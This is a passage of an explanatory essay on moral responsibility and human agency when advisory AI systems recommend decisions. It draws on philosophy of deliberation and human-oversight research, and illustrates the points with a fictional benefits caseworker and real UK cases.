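# Human agency and responsibility when an AI system advises the decision-maker

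## What an advisory AI system leaves for a person to decide

An advisory AI system gives information or recommendations to a person whom the law or an employer names as the decision-maker. Doctors use such systems to read medical images, recruiters to rank applicants, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and benefits officials to flag claims that may contain errors. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have asked what must hold for this person to remain the one who decides, to know that she does, and to be fairly held responsible.

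Some AI systems act by themselves, such as a self-driving car that brakes without a passenger's command. When such a system does harm, people look for someone to blame for its behaviour. Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that advisory systems raise a further problem, because a person takes the final action but it is unclear how much of the decision is hers. Whether a system is advisory depends on the procedure around it as well as on the software. A system that stops a payment only after an official confirms its suggestion is advisory, but the same model acts by itself if it stops the payment automatically unless an official objects in time.

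Zeiser also separates descriptive from prescriptive systems, terms he takes from business analytics. Descriptive advice states how things are or will be. For example, a model may class a mole as potentially cancerous, but someone must still choose between removing it, watching it and leaving it alone. Prescriptive advice names a course of action, such as a particular therapy. Users can nevertheless read a description as a prescription. Zeiser describes breast cancer software that uses other physicians' past decisions to predict how likely clinicians are to choose each treatment for a given patient, and a physician can read the most likely choice as a recommendation. Similarly, a benefits official would be treating a description as an instruction if she suspended payment every time an account was flagged. In October 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) issued its first notice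 requiring banks to flag accounts whose holders may no longer meet the rules for their benefits. "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing," according to DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*.

### The caseworker

For example, a caseworker in a benefits office might have ten minutes to decide each case. Her screen shows a claimant's file, a fraud score, which is descriptive advice, and the recommendation "suspend payment", which is prescriptive. The decision is formally hers, but she can approve the recommendation with one click, while overriding it requires a form that takes up a good part of her ten minutes.

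She is fictional, but offices like hers are close to existing. *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that US states, which face financial penalties if their food-stamp programmes make too many payment errors, are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications before benefits go out. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK) reports that the DWP is testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a UK welfare benefit, for review, and that the department promises its staff will always decide the selected cases. It also cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a critic of the department's tools, which found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. On that figure, a claim's selection is weak evidence that anything is wrong with it, and an official would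 need to know this to judge the claim well.

The override form also has a real counterpart in Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses to recommend cases for action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training materials after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

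The Home Office gave a different account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) reports the ministry as saying that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they find inappropriate, that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, and that an accepted action happens only once someone enters it in a separate casework system. The ministry also said that the tool suggests which case to take up next, never whether to grant an application. The ICO accepted this account. Still, officials who are free, and even encouraged, to reject a recommendation can find it quicker to accept. Judging whether this difference in effort matters would require knowing how often officials reject recommendations and how long they look at a case first. The Home Office also says that IPIC applies written rules and was not trained on data,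 so the problem of unequal effort does not depend on machine learning.

### Control and knowledge

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sets out the standard view that a person is morally responsible for an action if she had enough control over it and was suitably aware of what she was doing.

Many philosophers understand control as the ability to do otherwise. Others follow Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a person acting for her own reasons can be responsible even if she could not have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces the dispute. On either view, the caseworker needs more than an approve button. On the first, she needs an override that works and the time to use it. On Frankfurt's, she needs her own reasons for suspending the payment, which might include a well-founded trust in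 the tool.

The encyclopedia illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, so that she falls and breaks an arm. John may escape blame if he thought the button was a light switch. Philosophers have proposed four things a person must be aware of to be blameworthy: the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. To be blameworthy, then, the caseworker would have to know that her click stops a payment rather than just sending the file to a colleague. She would have to see that stopping a payment without good grounds wrongs the claimant, and that he may then be unable to pay his rent. She would also have to believe that she could permissibly do something else. Philosophers dispute this last requirement. Neil Levy holds that we can blame people only if they believed that alternatives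 were available. Carolina Sartorio replies that a person can be blameworthy while believing she had no alternative, as long as that belief played no part in her deliberation.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John ignored a conspicuous sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and that he can therefore be blamed for the accident. A caseworker who skipped the training session on what the fraud score measures is in the same position. A caseworker whose office never held such a session has a much better excuse.

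Philosophers also disagree about whether this awareness must be a conscious thought at the moment of action. Some think a stored belief is enough, since a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy. By her fortieth case of the week, the caseworker may no longer think about the override form, although she could describe it at once if a colleague asked. She has an excuse if conscious thought is required, at least when the lapse isn't her own fault, but not if a stored belief is enough.

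### Three kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several relations between a person and a decision. Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability, and David Shoemaker added answerability in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). A decision is attributable to a person when it expresses her own values and judgement. She is answerable when others can properly ask her for her reasons, and accountable when others can fairly blame, praise or sanction her. Zeiser frames the three as questions about whose decision it was, who is in a position to justify it, and who is to blame.

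Suppose the caseworker approves a suspension and the claimant turns out to have done nothing wrong. The decision is attributable to her if it reflects how she weighs the risk of fraud against the hardship of a household without income. Zeiser is concerned that a recommendation can contain value judgements the user has never endorsed. Answerability comes up when the claimant calls to ask why his money has stopped. If she says only that the score was high, he learns very little about his case. Accountability is at issue when her supervisor considers disciplining her. The ten minutes and the form then matter because they bear on how much control she had and how much she could have known.

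The answers can differ for the same decision. A manager sometimes takes the blame for her employee's choice. A caseworker who relied on an opaque score may be unable to justify the suspension and still deserve blame for negligence. Some philosophers nevertheless want fewer categories. Angela Smith argues that openness to demands for justification is the only kind of responsibility, and scholars of public administration often treat the duty to explain and the exposure to sanctions as a single relation between an official and a parliament or court. An office that uses advisory systems has a practical reason to keep the three apart, because a remedy for one can leave another unchanged. For example, a better explanation of the fraud score would help the caseworker answer the claimant but would not give her more time to disagree with the score.

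### Responsibility gaps

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies the conditions of control and knowledge to machines that learn. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for a defective one. This division doesn't fit a machine that changes its own rules in use. Matthias imagines a learning elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, which proves costly. Nobody, including the manufacturer, could have predicted this, so it seems unjust to hold any person responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines these gaps more generally as cases where we have a strong intuition that there is more responsibility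 than the leading theories allow us to assign to anyone. It also notes that some philosophers deny that such gaps exist.

Having a person review an AI system's advice may not settle who is responsible for the harm it leads to, because that person may be unable to check the advice properly. Matthias considered having a human expert verify each diagnosis made by software that detects lung cancer in biopsy images, and take responsibility for it. He called this the trivial solution and rejected it because the developers meant the software for places without an expert, and nobody would need it where one was available. The benefits office does have a caseworker, but an office that could have people thoroughly investigate every claim would have less use for a fraud score, and ten minutes may not be enough for her to verify anything.

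In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which harm occurs but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software. In the terms used above, the first gap concerns the blame side of accountability, and the second is a failure of answerability. The public accountability gap concerns officials who owe the public an explanation. Caseworkers once had wide discretion and met claimants face to face. Digital systems moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work is harder for the public to examine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia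 Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not disclose why their welfare systems had failed in some US states.

The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises before any harm is done. Active responsibility is a professional's obligation to promote certain goals and prevent damage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see a gap when people who design, use or interact with AI are not sufficiently aware of their obligations, or not sufficiently able or motivated to meet them. One of their examples is a manager in an IT company who sincerely believes that limiting her products' effects on privacy or political freedom is not part of her job. Another is a group of soldiers with a new AI-based weapon who know they must obey international law but break it because they had too little training or could not resist pressure from their superiors.

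Most of the literature on active responsibility is about engineers, but the analysis fits the caseworker closely. She may not know that she is obliged to check the score, because she believes that her job is to clear the queue and that the supplier is responsible for the score's accuracy. She may know that she should check but be unable to, because her screen does not show the bank records behind the score or because the ten minutes run out. Or she may be able to check but have little motive, since the form takes time and nobody asks about the cases she approves. A training session could solve the first problem but would not help with the other two.

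Da Silva objects to putting all four problems under one name. He argues that they have different causes and that solving one can leave another unsolved. For example, explaining a decision to the public does not make anyone owe the victim redress. This is a fair objection to the shared name, but it does not show that the fourth problem is unreal. For someone who has yet to decide, the fourth is the most pressing because it concerns what she does next. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would address all four by designing for meaningful human control, which roughly requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands it.

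### Having power and believing that one has it

The definition of the active responsibility gap lists awareness and ability together, but a person may be able to act without knowing it, or believe that she can act when she cannot.

Suppose the override form works, but badly worded guidance has led the caseworker to believe that it is only for technical faults. She approves a suspension that she thinks is wrong. She had the control that responsibility requires but didn't know her alternatives, so whether she deserves blame depends largely on whether she ought to have found out. Now suppose that she knows about the form, fills it in carefully and believes that the claimant will receive his money, but an automatic process that ignores overrides has already stopped the payment. Although her decision expresses her values and she can give reasons for it, it would be unfair to blame her for the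 claimant's loss. A colleague could fix the first problem simply by telling her what the form is for. In the second case, reminding her that the final decision is hers would make things worse, because it would confirm her false belief that she controls the payment.

Something close to the second situation happened at the UK border, with a database in place of an AI adviser. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border information platform with a system called Helios. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old platform in real time, but under Helios only the owner of the source data could change a record. Over the next ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the records, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. The Home Office acknowledged that other staff may not have reported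 errors because they did not know how. Meanwhile, inaccurate records led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. The Home Office later opened a temporary reporting channel. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and around 5,000 incorrect records had been removed from the system.

A caseworker may also know that she has the power to override the system but not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it as over-reliance on automated recommendations. That definition would cover a caseworker who approves a suspension without opening the file, but not one who reads the file and agrees.

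## What a person must believe about her own options in order to deliberate

Many philosophers hold that people can deliberate only about what they take to be up to them. For example, a caseworker who believes that an AI system decides whether a claimant's payments stop has little reason to weigh up his file. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must believe about her options in order to deliberate. Their dispute bears on awareness of agency, the decision-maker's belief that she can accept, change or reject the advice and that the choice is hers.

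### Acting under the idea of freedom

Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement in the third chapter of his *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). He argued that a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom", meaning that whoever acts for reasons must regard herself as free while she does so. If she consciously let something outside her reason direct her judgement, she would think that an outside impulse had settled the question, and she could not regard the judgement as her own. So anyone who reasons must treat her reason as the author of its own principles. Kant applied this to reasoning about what to do, and concluded that a person's will can be her own only if she regards it as free.

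Kant did not claim to have proved that anyone is free. In a footnote, he said he wanted to avoid having to prove it, because the laws that would bind a free being also bind one who cannot act without thinking of herself as free. If he is right, the caseworker cannot escape her duties to claimants by pointing out that free will may be an illusion. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good*, philosophers still dispute how to interpret Kant's arguments and whether they succeed.

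Dana Nelkin develops Kant's idea in a 2011 book that the website Information Philosopher quotes at length. She argues that people have a sense of freedom because they can consider reasons in order to decide, whereas they are subject to perceptual illusions because of human physiology. On this view, nobody has to teach the caseworker to think of herself as free, but she can still stop believing that a particular choice is hers, for example if she comes to think that a payment will stop regardless of what she does. Kant's argument concerns agency in general, so applying it to the caseworker's remark requires a more exact account of what she must believe about her options.

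### Why each option might have to seem open

In this debate, deliberating means trying to work out what to do when the options exclude one another. It differs from predicting one's own behaviour. In *Sceptical Deliberations*, Chevarie-Cossette (2020) distinguishes the question "Shall I?", which a person answers by making a decision, from "Will I?", which she answers by forming a belief. A caseworker who guesses from past experience that she will approve the next recommendation has not yet decided to approve it.

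Richard Taylor and Peter van Inwagen defended the view that a deliberator must believe she can take each of the options she is considering. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To deliberate about whether to do A or B is to try to settle, by making a decision, which of them to do.
2. Anyone who does this shows by her behaviour that she believes she can do A and believes she can do B.
3. Anyone who thinks that one of the two is closed to her believes that there is at least one of them she cannot do, even if she does not know which.
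4. These beliefs contradict each other, and a person does not deliberate rationally if she has contradictory beliefs about the options she is weighing.
5. She therefore cannot rationally deliberate between A and B while she thinks that either is closed to her.

Both philosophers supported the argument with examples. Van Inwagen imagines a person in a room with two doors who believes one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but does not know which is which. He doubts that this person can deliberate about which door to leave by. Taylor's example, which Cohen quotes in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, is a soldier who knows he must obey the daily order about carrying arms. His superiors have already posted today's order, but he has not seen it. He can wonder whether he will be carrying a weapon later, but it seems he cannot deliberate about whether to arm himself.

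Van Inwagen sets a demanding standard for an open option. In *Metaphysics* (2009) he compares time to a road with forks, and says a person has free will if she is sometimes able to take more than one of them. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. He thinks this would leave only one fork open at any time. A determinist who agrees with him about what determinism rules out would therefore contradict herself whenever she deliberated.

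The belief that an option is open need not be true. Van Inwagen describes a man who deliberates about leaving a room without knowing that it is locked. The man can still reason about whether to go, although he cannot leave.

### Weaker conditions

Determinists seem to deliberate. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, reports that he chose his clothes one morning by considering the weather, his plans and the people he might see, while believing that causes beyond his control determined his choice. He is more certain that he deliberated while believing this than he is of any philosophical argument to the contrary. His opponents can answer that he deliberated, but not rationally.

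*Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan 1986) gives an account on which Caruso's morning involved no contradiction. Kapitan imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. The hiker says that he can take either branch, depending on which he chooses, and that he hasn't decided yet. He also says that he is unaware of anything that will cause him to choose one of them, and that the choice is up to him "as far as I can tell". Kapitan takes this last phrase seriously. The hiker has no belief that anything determines his choice, but it doesn't follow that he believes nothing determines it.

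Kapitan therefore proposes two conditions for regarding an action as open. The deliberator must assume that she would do it if and only if she chose to (the presumption of efficacy) and that nothing she believes settles whether she will do it (the presumption of contingency). He shows with two examples that she needs both. Nadia, in an ice cream shop, believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she is convinced that her dislike of the taste and fear of a rash will keep her from choosing it, so she does not regard chocolate as open. A man in a room with one door knows that at 11 a.m. it will either fly open or stay locked. His beliefs don't settle which, but he cannot deliberate about whether to open the door because his choice would have no effect.

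Derk Pereboom sets similar conditions. A deliberator must not be certain that she will take a given option, or that she will not, and she must not think that anything she treats as settled rules it out. She must also believe that if her deliberation led her to judge an option best, she would normally take it as a result. Nelkin requires her to believe that her deliberation explains why she does one thing rather than another, such as ordering an appetiser instead of a salad.

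The person with two doors meets the uncertainty condition because she does not know which door she will leave by. She fails the efficacy condition because she knows that one of the doors would not let her out even if she judged it best to leave that way. As Nelkin observes, she can still deliberate about which handle to jiggle. The soldier's deliberation would make no difference either, since the army has already decided for him. Kapitan, Nelkin and Pereboom can thus explain the examples without van Inwagen's requirement.

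The two sides disagree about another version of Nadia's case. She has ruled out chocolate and is considering the other 32 flavours. An astrologer has convinced her that it is already determined that she will not choose a particular one of them, although she doesn't know which. If van Inwagen is right, she cannot rationally deliberate. Kapitan finds this conclusion unreasonable, because she is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get whichever flavour she chooses. He admits that this is a clash of intuitions, which may need experimental psychology to settle.

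The weaker conditions also have critics. *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom cannot explain why deliberation would be irrational in one scenario and appropriate in another. In Cohen's counterexample, Betty can press a button that gives her $1,000 or one that gives the money to Oxfam. She believes that whichever button she presses, someone will have manipulated her into pressing it. Cohen argues that she meets all the weaker conditions and still cannot deliberate rationally, while Caruso holds that she can.

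Chevarie-Cossette thinks that both sides require deliberators to believe too much. In his example, James is choosing between two streets on his way to work. James hasn't checked whether either is blocked, so he doesn't strictly believe that both are open. He reasonably assumes that they are, and chooses. Chevarie-Cossette concludes that a deliberator only has to lack the belief that one of her options is closed. He still agrees with van Inwagen about people who think they never have real alternatives. Decisions help us to plan, and in his view a person cannot sensibly plan to go for a run if she believes that either running or swimming is impossible for her but doesn't know which.

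### What "the system decides" could mean

The caseworker's remark is about one kind of decision in one office, not determinism in general, so the philosophers largely agree about her case even though they disagree about Nadia and the astrologer.

She may mean that the payment stops whatever she clicks. In that case she is like the person with two doors, and she can deliberate about which button to press but not about whether to suspend the payment. Or she may mean that her office requires her to follow every recommendation. She is then like the soldier who has not read his order, because when she opens a file she doesn't yet know whether the tool will recommend suspension. She doesn't know what she will do, but she thinks that her own view of the claim will make no difference to what she does. On either interpretation, van Inwagen would say that she does not believe that suspending the payment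 and continuing it are both open to her, and Pereboom would say that she does not believe in the efficacy of her deliberation. They would agree that she cannot rationally deliberate about the suspension.

She could also mean that she always approves. In that case nothing blocks her, and she is certain of the outcome only because she has adopted a policy. Kapitan points out that people often say they "cannot" do something because they have already decided to do something else, not because they think they would fail if they tried. She could reopen the question with the next file. If her manager knew from the records that she accepts 98 of 100 recommendations, he could predict her next choice with some confidence, but his prediction would not stop her from deliberating about it.

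A newly hired caseworker might have no opinion about whether overrides work. On Chevarie-Cossette's account, she can still deliberate because she can assume that they do, as James assumes that the streets are open. Deliberation therefore requires less than full awareness of agency, which includes believing that she can reject the advice. A colleague could still end her deliberation by telling her, truly or falsely, that overrides never go through.

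She doesn't have to be thinking about any of these beliefs while she deliberates. Kapitan prefers to speak of what a deliberator takes for granted, since she may be unable to put it into words.

### Seeing oneself as responsible

A caseworker can stop payments without ever deliberating, but John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that her responsibility for doing so still depends on her beliefs about herself. On their account, a responsible person has taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces her actions, such as her ordinary practical reasoning. She does this by coming to believe that her choices have effects in the world and that she is a fair target of what Peter Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, and hence of praise and blame. She must also base these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. In *The Free Will Revolution*, Fischer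 writes that such a person makes the mechanism her own, and that she can truly say "I did it my way" if she meets some further conditions, including suitable responsiveness to reasons.

*Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2000) supports the requirement with the example of a sailor whose rudder has broken through no fault of his own. Knowing that it is broken, he becomes passive about the boat's direction, and we do not hold him responsible for where it goes. The caseworker is in a similar position if she believes that her clicks change nothing, although, unlike the sailor, she may be wrong about what the override form can do.

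A new tool raises a difficulty for this account. Suppose the caseworker has decided claims from paper files for ten years, always accepting criticism for her mistakes, and her office then introduces the fraud score. If approving a recommendation belongs to the practical reasoning she has always used, she has already taken responsibility for it. If it is a new mechanism, she has not taken responsibility for it until she sees those approvals as hers too. Some critics complain that philosophers can divide mechanisms to get whatever verdict they want. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, thinks the account generally survives this complaint, but it is hard to see what would settle the caseworker's case.

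Alfred Mele pressed the best-known objection to the account, which is that people could escape responsibility by refusing to see themselves as responsible. Mele's character Phil becomes convinced, after much reflection, that moral responsibility is a useful myth. He still cares about his own and other people's well-being and acts accordingly. He does not seem to be a bystander to his own life. If he treats someone badly, it seems odd that his philosophical opinions should protect him from blame.

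Fischer and Ravizza reply that blame is a response to a quality in how a person acts, which they call self-engagement. Phil lacks it because he does not see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. People can still properly respond to him with sanctions, incentives and attitudes that resemble the reactive ones. Fischer and Ravizza admit that their reply is incomplete and that they find the underlying intuition hard to argue for.

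The reply would make some difference in the benefits office, because a supervisor could still retrain or sanction a caseworker who shared Phil's views, even if nobody could fairly resent her. But the reply does not remove the oddity. The sailor's example supports the claim that a person must believe her choices have effects, because without that belief she has no reason to steer. Phil has that belief. He lacks only the belief that he is a fair target of blame, and the example gives little reason to think that this belief is necessary.

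Pereboom objects that having the right beliefs about oneself may not be enough for responsibility. He imagines neuroscientists who press a button to make a man, Plum, reason more selfishly just before Plum decides whether to kill someone. Plum still responds to reasons, since he would have refrained if he had just heard about a higher-than-expected salary increase. Pereboom argues that Plum owns his reasoning as much as someone who behaves badly after disappointing news, but that Plum is not responsible for the killing. He adds that manipulators could even induce the beliefs that Fischer and Ravizza require, and Fischer and Ravizza accept this possibility.

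An office could try to induce such beliefs by more ordinary means, such as displaying "You are responsible for this decision" above every recommendation. If that message were the caseworker's only reason to think her choice has effects, she probably would not meet the evidence requirement. But the requirement may be too strong in other cases. A caseworker who believed in her powers only because of a horoscope, and who used them after thinking hard about a claim, would still seem responsible for the result.

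### Bad faith and honest error

Phil sincerely believes that he is not responsible, but Jean-Paul Sartre was interested in people who disown their choices less sincerely. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943) he described bad faith, a kind of lie in which a person hides from herself something that she must in some sense know. One of his examples is a café waiter whose movements are a little too precise, as though he were playing the part of a waiter. The waiter treats his duties as if they were fixed properties of an object, and acts as if he had to get up at five each morning, although he could stay in bed and risk losing his job. Sartre thought that people deceive themselves by settling for weak evidence and not looking further. He also counted the opposite denial as bad faith, in which a person pretends that the facts of her past and situation have no hold on her.

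Bad faith about one's options involves denying an option that one knows one has, whereas a person who is honestly mistaken does not know that she has it. If the caseworker was misled about the override form by her office's guidance, she is sincere when she says that the system decides, and an explanation will probably change her mind. If she is in bad faith, she already knows what the explanation would teach her, and she may agree with it and still tell the next claimant that the system decides.

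Her words alone do not show which of these is true, but her conduct might. If she has overridden the tool twice this month for claimants who were in tears on the phone, she knows that she can do it. It is also reasonable to suspect her if she avoids the training session on how overrides work. But a busy caseworker may also forget the form without hiding anything from herself. In a similar case described by Kapitan, a Mr Hawkins decides in the morning to take his son bowling at three, but later, preoccupied with work, he considers a game of golf. He still has his earlier intention, as he shows by readily accepting his secretary's reminder.

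She may also be exaggerating. People often say "I had no choice" when they mean that the alternative was too burdensome, and she has little time to fill in the form. Sartre's waiter can still choose to stay in bed even though he might lose his job, so by that standard she has a choice too. However, having an option doesn't make her blameworthy for not using it. If overriding would make her miss her targets and lose her post, she could reasonably ask to be judged less harshly than someone who would lose only a few minutes.

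If the caseworker made an honest mistake because she relied on her office's guidance, some of the blame belongs to whoever wrote it. If she spoke in bad faith, she cannot plead ignorance, because she knew about the option. She wrongs the claimant a second time by misinforming him, since he may not ask her to reconsider if he thinks no person can. If the payment stops whatever she clicks, her remark is true, and the claimant should take his complaint to the people who set up the procedure.

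This distinction removes part of Mele's objection. Fischer and Ravizza require certain beliefs for responsibility, and a person can have a belief that she refuses to admit. A caseworker in bad faith knows that her choices affect claimants, and she may also know that they could fairly resent her. She therefore does not escape responsibility by denying these beliefs. Phil remains a problem for their account because he sincerely rejects one of the required beliefs.

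### What the situation has to provide

An employer controls much of the evidence a caseworker has about her options, though it cannot make her honest with herself. The belief that she can reject a recommendation must be available to her when she decides. Someone has to tell her that the override form exists and what it is for, and her managers must not give her reason to think they have ruled out using it. Giving her no such reason may be enough on the accounts of deliberation, but Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility requires a positive belief that her choices have effects.

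The belief must also be true if a person's deliberation is to make a difference. The man in van Inwagen's locked room believes that he can leave, so he can deliberate about whether to, but he will stay in the room whatever he decides. A caseworker whose overrides have no effect is in the same position. Her beliefs cannot settle what makes her power to override real.

Finally, she needs evidence. The most direct evidence would be seeing that the claimant received his money after she rejected a recommendation. Such evidence can go out of date. The UK border staff who kept reporting errors to the old team after the switch to Helios had probably seen that team fix errors before, so their belief may have been reasonable, though it was false. Somebody would have had to tell them that the procedure had changed.

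A caseworker can deliberate without evidence that overrides always work. Chevarie-Cossette suggests that a person can rationally choose among a hundred options while knowing that one is blocked, but not while knowing that only one is available. By similar reasoning, the caseworker could keep deliberating about suspensions if she knew that one override in a hundred got lost, but hardly if she knew that only one in a hundred went through.

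## What real power to decide consists in

A caseworker can have good evidence that she is able to stop a wrongful suspension and still be unable to do it. Her override may have no effect, or she may be too tired to use it properly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively, and treats reducing risk as the main aim of oversight. The account also covers advisory systems, such as a tool that recommends university applicants to an admissions committee. In the benefits office, the main risk is that a claimant loses money he is entitled to.

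### Four conditions

A person has causal power if she can make enough of a difference to the relevant part of the world, here the claimant's payment. How much power she needs depends on the setting. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while the admissions committee may only need the ability to disregard a recommendation and report problems to the supplier. The caseworker whose careful override could not undo an automatic suspension lacked causal power. If she had known that overrides had no effect, she would have lacked only causal power.

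Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation in which one is deciding, including what the system is doing, how one can intervene and what would happen next. Suppose the fraud score rises sharply whenever a claimant changes address, and nobody has told the caseworkers. One caseworker is able to override the system, is thinking clearly and wants to be fair. She still suspends the payments of a man who has just moved into a hostel, because she takes his high score as evidence of fraud.

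Self-control means that the person can choose any course of action in her situation and then carry it out. Drugs, a seizure or lack of sleep can take it away. Boredom can too, for example when a person oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and so little happens that anyone's mind would wander. A person whose mind has wandered will usually not know about the danger either. A caseworker at the end of a double shift lacks only self-control if she sees that a claim is sound and means to reject the system's recommendation to deny it, but clicks "approve" on the recommendation out of exhausted habit. A person can act quickly and still have self-control. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when a worker hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures someone.

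Finally, a person has fitting intentions if she wants to do her job properly. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees an admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. A caseworker who approves everything on Friday afternoon so that she can leave early has a milder version of the same defect. Sterz and colleagues find counterparts in Article 14 of the EU AI Act to the other three conditions, but little about intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of interfaces and jobs, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people who intend harm, though more satisfying work might make good intentions more likely.

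All four conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague because some settings require more power and knowledge than others, and they do not try to say how much is enough.

### Pseudo-options

A pseudo-option is a choice that seems to give a person influence but cannot change anything that matters. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a broken stop button and a workplace where the person's actions are disregarded by default. They distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for no reason.

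By this standard the caseworker's override form is a real option because it works, though an unattractive one because it takes her time. It would become a pseudo-option if it took twelve minutes to complete and the software approved every open case after ten minutes, or if a supervisor reversed every override without reading it.

A form that takes nine of her ten minutes is harder to classify. She can complete it, so she has causal power, but that leaves her one minute to read the file. If she spends all ten minutes reading, she knows enough to override but has no time to do it. She can meet either condition, but hardly both in the same case. An office that checked the conditions separately would miss this.

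Restricted options may also affect how people see their own part in an outcome. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

### Does effectiveness equal responsibility plus good intentions?

Sterz and colleagues define a person as morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. These are also their first three conditions for effective oversight. The fourth is fitting intentions, so an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They add the fourth condition because someone like the racist overseer is fully responsible for what he does to the applicants but useless as a safeguard.

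Responsibility and effectiveness can exist without each other, even when intentions are good. Equating them is still attractive in practice, because the same measures can support both. An office that provides a working override, a clear explanation of the score and reasonable hours protects claimants and also makes it fair to hold caseworkers responsible.

Suppose the payment software suspends every flagged claim at midnight, whatever the caseworker does, and she doesn't know this. At noon she reads a file, concludes that the claimant is hiding income and suspends the payment herself. She could not have prevented the suspension, so she gave the claimant no protection. Yet she ordered it for her own reasons, and followers of Frankfurt would say that she is responsible for it. Sterz and colleagues are not clear about such cases. Their definition of self-control requires that she can take any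 path, which sounds like the ability to do otherwise. But in a footnote they explain it as guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's term for acting from a mechanism that is one's own and responds to reasons. A person can have guidance control without being able to bring about any alternative. Protecting the claimant requires the first, stricter reading. Philosophers have long disputed whether blame requires it too, and the equation does not settle that question.

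The definition also doesn't cover earlier faults. A caseworker who comes to work drunk lacks self-control, so under the definition she is not responsible for the files she mishandles that afternoon. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she was responsible for drinking and for the risk she took. That is plausible, but it needs a rule that extends responsibility for an earlier choice to the harm that later results.

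A larger difficulty is that the employer or its supplier controls most of the factors that Sterz and colleagues list as helping or hindering oversight, which include intervention options, understandable output, training, exhaustion, job design and time pressure. Even a duty to give reasons can help or hinder. People who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention, but they may also avoid overriding a system if they would have to file a report, such as the caseworker's form, and doubt that they could justify the override.

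So the equation makes her responsibility depend on conditions that her employer controls. If her manager cuts the ten minutes to five, she may no longer know enough to be responsible for the mistakes she misses. We already accept that the sailor is not responsible for his course once his rudder has broken, so this dependence is no reason to reject the account. It would be troubling, though, if an office could get rid of responsibility altogether by making the work impossible. Sterz and colleagues can mostly avoid this result, because on their account several people can be responsible for the same risk. A manager who knows what the shorter time will do, and imposes it anyway, meets all three conditions himself. But if he took the target from a supplier's brochure and never saw the score's error rate, perhaps neither he nor the caseworker is responsible for a particular wrongful suspension,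 unless his ignorance was his own fault.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) examine the phrase "meaningful human control", which many governments and campaigners had adopted in debates about autonomous weapons without a detailed theory of what it meant. They argue that a person can be present without having control, since they might only press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Even someone whose intentional actions help cause the outcome may lack control if they misjudge what the system can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore apply Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control to the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules that produces an action, rather than only to the individual overseer. This arrangement must meet two conditions, tracking and tracing.

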